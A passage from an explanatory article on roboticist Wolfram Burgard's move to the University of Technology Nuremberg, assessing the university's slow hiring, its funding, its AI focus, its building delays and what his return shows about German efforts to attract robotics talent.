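The slow hiring is more worrying. In November 2024 the two departments had 16 professors, nine of them in Burgard's, according to UTN (2024). A year later the government counted 18, with one offer outstanding and five searches under way. Even if UTN hired six professors a year, it would need about 30 years to reach 200.

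The government called it "particularly impressive" that the university had raised over €1.5 million in outside research funding in the first three quarters of 2025. That is less than Burgard's European grant alone, although a small university should raise more as its many recent appointees settle in. All these figures come from UTN or the government that founded it, and both want it to succeed. In April 2026 the German Accreditation Council approved UTN's system for checking the quality of its teaching. This is useful outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether the research is worth the money.

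The plan has also changed since Burgard arrived. Bavaria hired him to build a Department of Engineering that would bring together all the engineering disciplines. In December 2023 Markus Söder, the state's premier, announced that UTN would focus on AI, and in November 2024 the university approved a new name for Burgard's department, Computer Science & Artificial Intelligence. A separate Department of Mechatronic Engineering will cover the mechanics, electronics and software needed to build a robot's body, but a year later it still had no founding chair. UTN has started with AI, though Burgard told Tian in 2024 that Europe had to catch up in hardware as well as in embodied intelligence.

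Some of the research resembles the examples he gave Tian. In the Nuremberg Metropolitan Region's *Meeting Real-World Challenges*, a promotional article, Reihaneh Mirjalili of his group describes her work on a vacuum-cleaning robot that decides which objects to steer around, such as a cable, and which to suck up, such as a crumb. Another researcher, Tanja Kaiser, works on teams of robots that carry large objects together, which could be useful in logistics. Mirjalili said she moved to Nuremberg mainly to work in Burgard's group. Hiring a famous professor is supposed to attract researchers in this way, but she had previously studied in Munich, so in her case he attracted talent from elsewhere in Bavaria.

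Burgard sounds content. When he received a career award in Atlanta in May 2025, he said that UTN's "dynamic, innovation-driven environment" offered "ideal conditions" for his research, according to the University of Technology Nuremberg (2025). People tend to praise their employer in its press releases, so the remark is weak evidence. It is also compatible with his gloomier remarks about Europe, since a department can be good even if Europe as a whole is slow.

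UTN shows that a project can be slow even when its backers are optimistic. The Bavarian government calls it a "project of the century" and has found the money, yet it expects the four new buildings to be ready only by winter 2029/30, almost nine years after the university's founding. Rented premises let research begin earlier. By contrast, Toyota presented TRI's initial technical team about two months after announcing the institute. A company can hire people faster than a state can build a university, and nobody should expect the same speed from both. The politicians behind UTN are already very enthusiastic, and more enthusiasm would not get the buildings finished sooner.

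Other projects are meant to share resources between institutions. UTN is a partner in the Robotics Institute Germany, a national research network that held the first German Robotics Conference in Nuremberg in March 2025. Burgard also takes part in AI.BAY, the Bavarian AI Foundation Model Initiative, which the state's science ministry is funding from 2025 to 2028. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to their own purposes. The government also plans a generative AI laboratory at UTN, which would be open to other universities, companies and medical partners, and wants to connect it with the Bavarian foundation model.

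How much AI.BAY can do for robotics depends on its data. Burgard thinks robots also need models trained on touch, so by his standard a Bavarian model trained only on text and images would be of limited use in robotics.

### What one career can show

Burgard's return shows that a German university can hire a leading roboticist who has worked in California, but not how often this happens. He had already won Germany's most prestigious research prize, he knew the country's universities well, and Bavaria could offer him up to €5 million and a department to design. Most of the people Germany might lose or win back are more like a 28-year-old with a new doctorate in machine learning, who has none of these advantages.

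In *The LexLeCun or how to deal with U.S. talents?*, an opinion column for the Hannover Messe industrial fair, Weber (2025) quotes Thomas Hurd of Zeki Research, a London firm that studies the movement of talent. Hurd said that people with doctorates were looking for new challenges "even if we don't pay as much in Europe", and that they were particularly interested in the UK and Germany. He gave no numbers for how many had moved to either country.

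Weber doubts that German universities could take them. He says they lack funding, offices and laboratories, and that one appointment he followed from a distance dragged on. He would first try to keep Europe's good doctoral graduates, many of whom leave for American resources. UTN's building schedule and slow hiring partly support his doubts, but Burgard is not its only prominent recruit from abroad. Michael Huth, its president since October 2024, came from Imperial College London, where he headed the computing department.

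Russ Tedrake, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was also a TRI executive, as senior vice president for large behaviour models, which are AI models that control a robot's movements. He started a company, Walden Robotics, in January 2026, and by his account in the CoRL programme it put its first robot into a working factory two months later. Burgard's department took 20 months to get its first eight students, though the comparison is unfair because teaching students and deploying a robot are different jobs, and Burgard could presumably have started a company in Germany. Still, Tedrake's route puts robots into factories soonest, and Burgard's will succeed only if his students and staff go on to do something similar in Europe.

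Researchers could measure this by following everyone who finishes a robotics doctorate in Germany over several years and recording who leaves for the US, who comes back and what sort of work they do. If many left early in their careers and only established professors returned, awards like the Professorship of Excellence would be bringing back a few well-known researchers while Germany kept losing a larger number of younger ones. UTN could start with its own graduates, since there are still few enough to contact individually.
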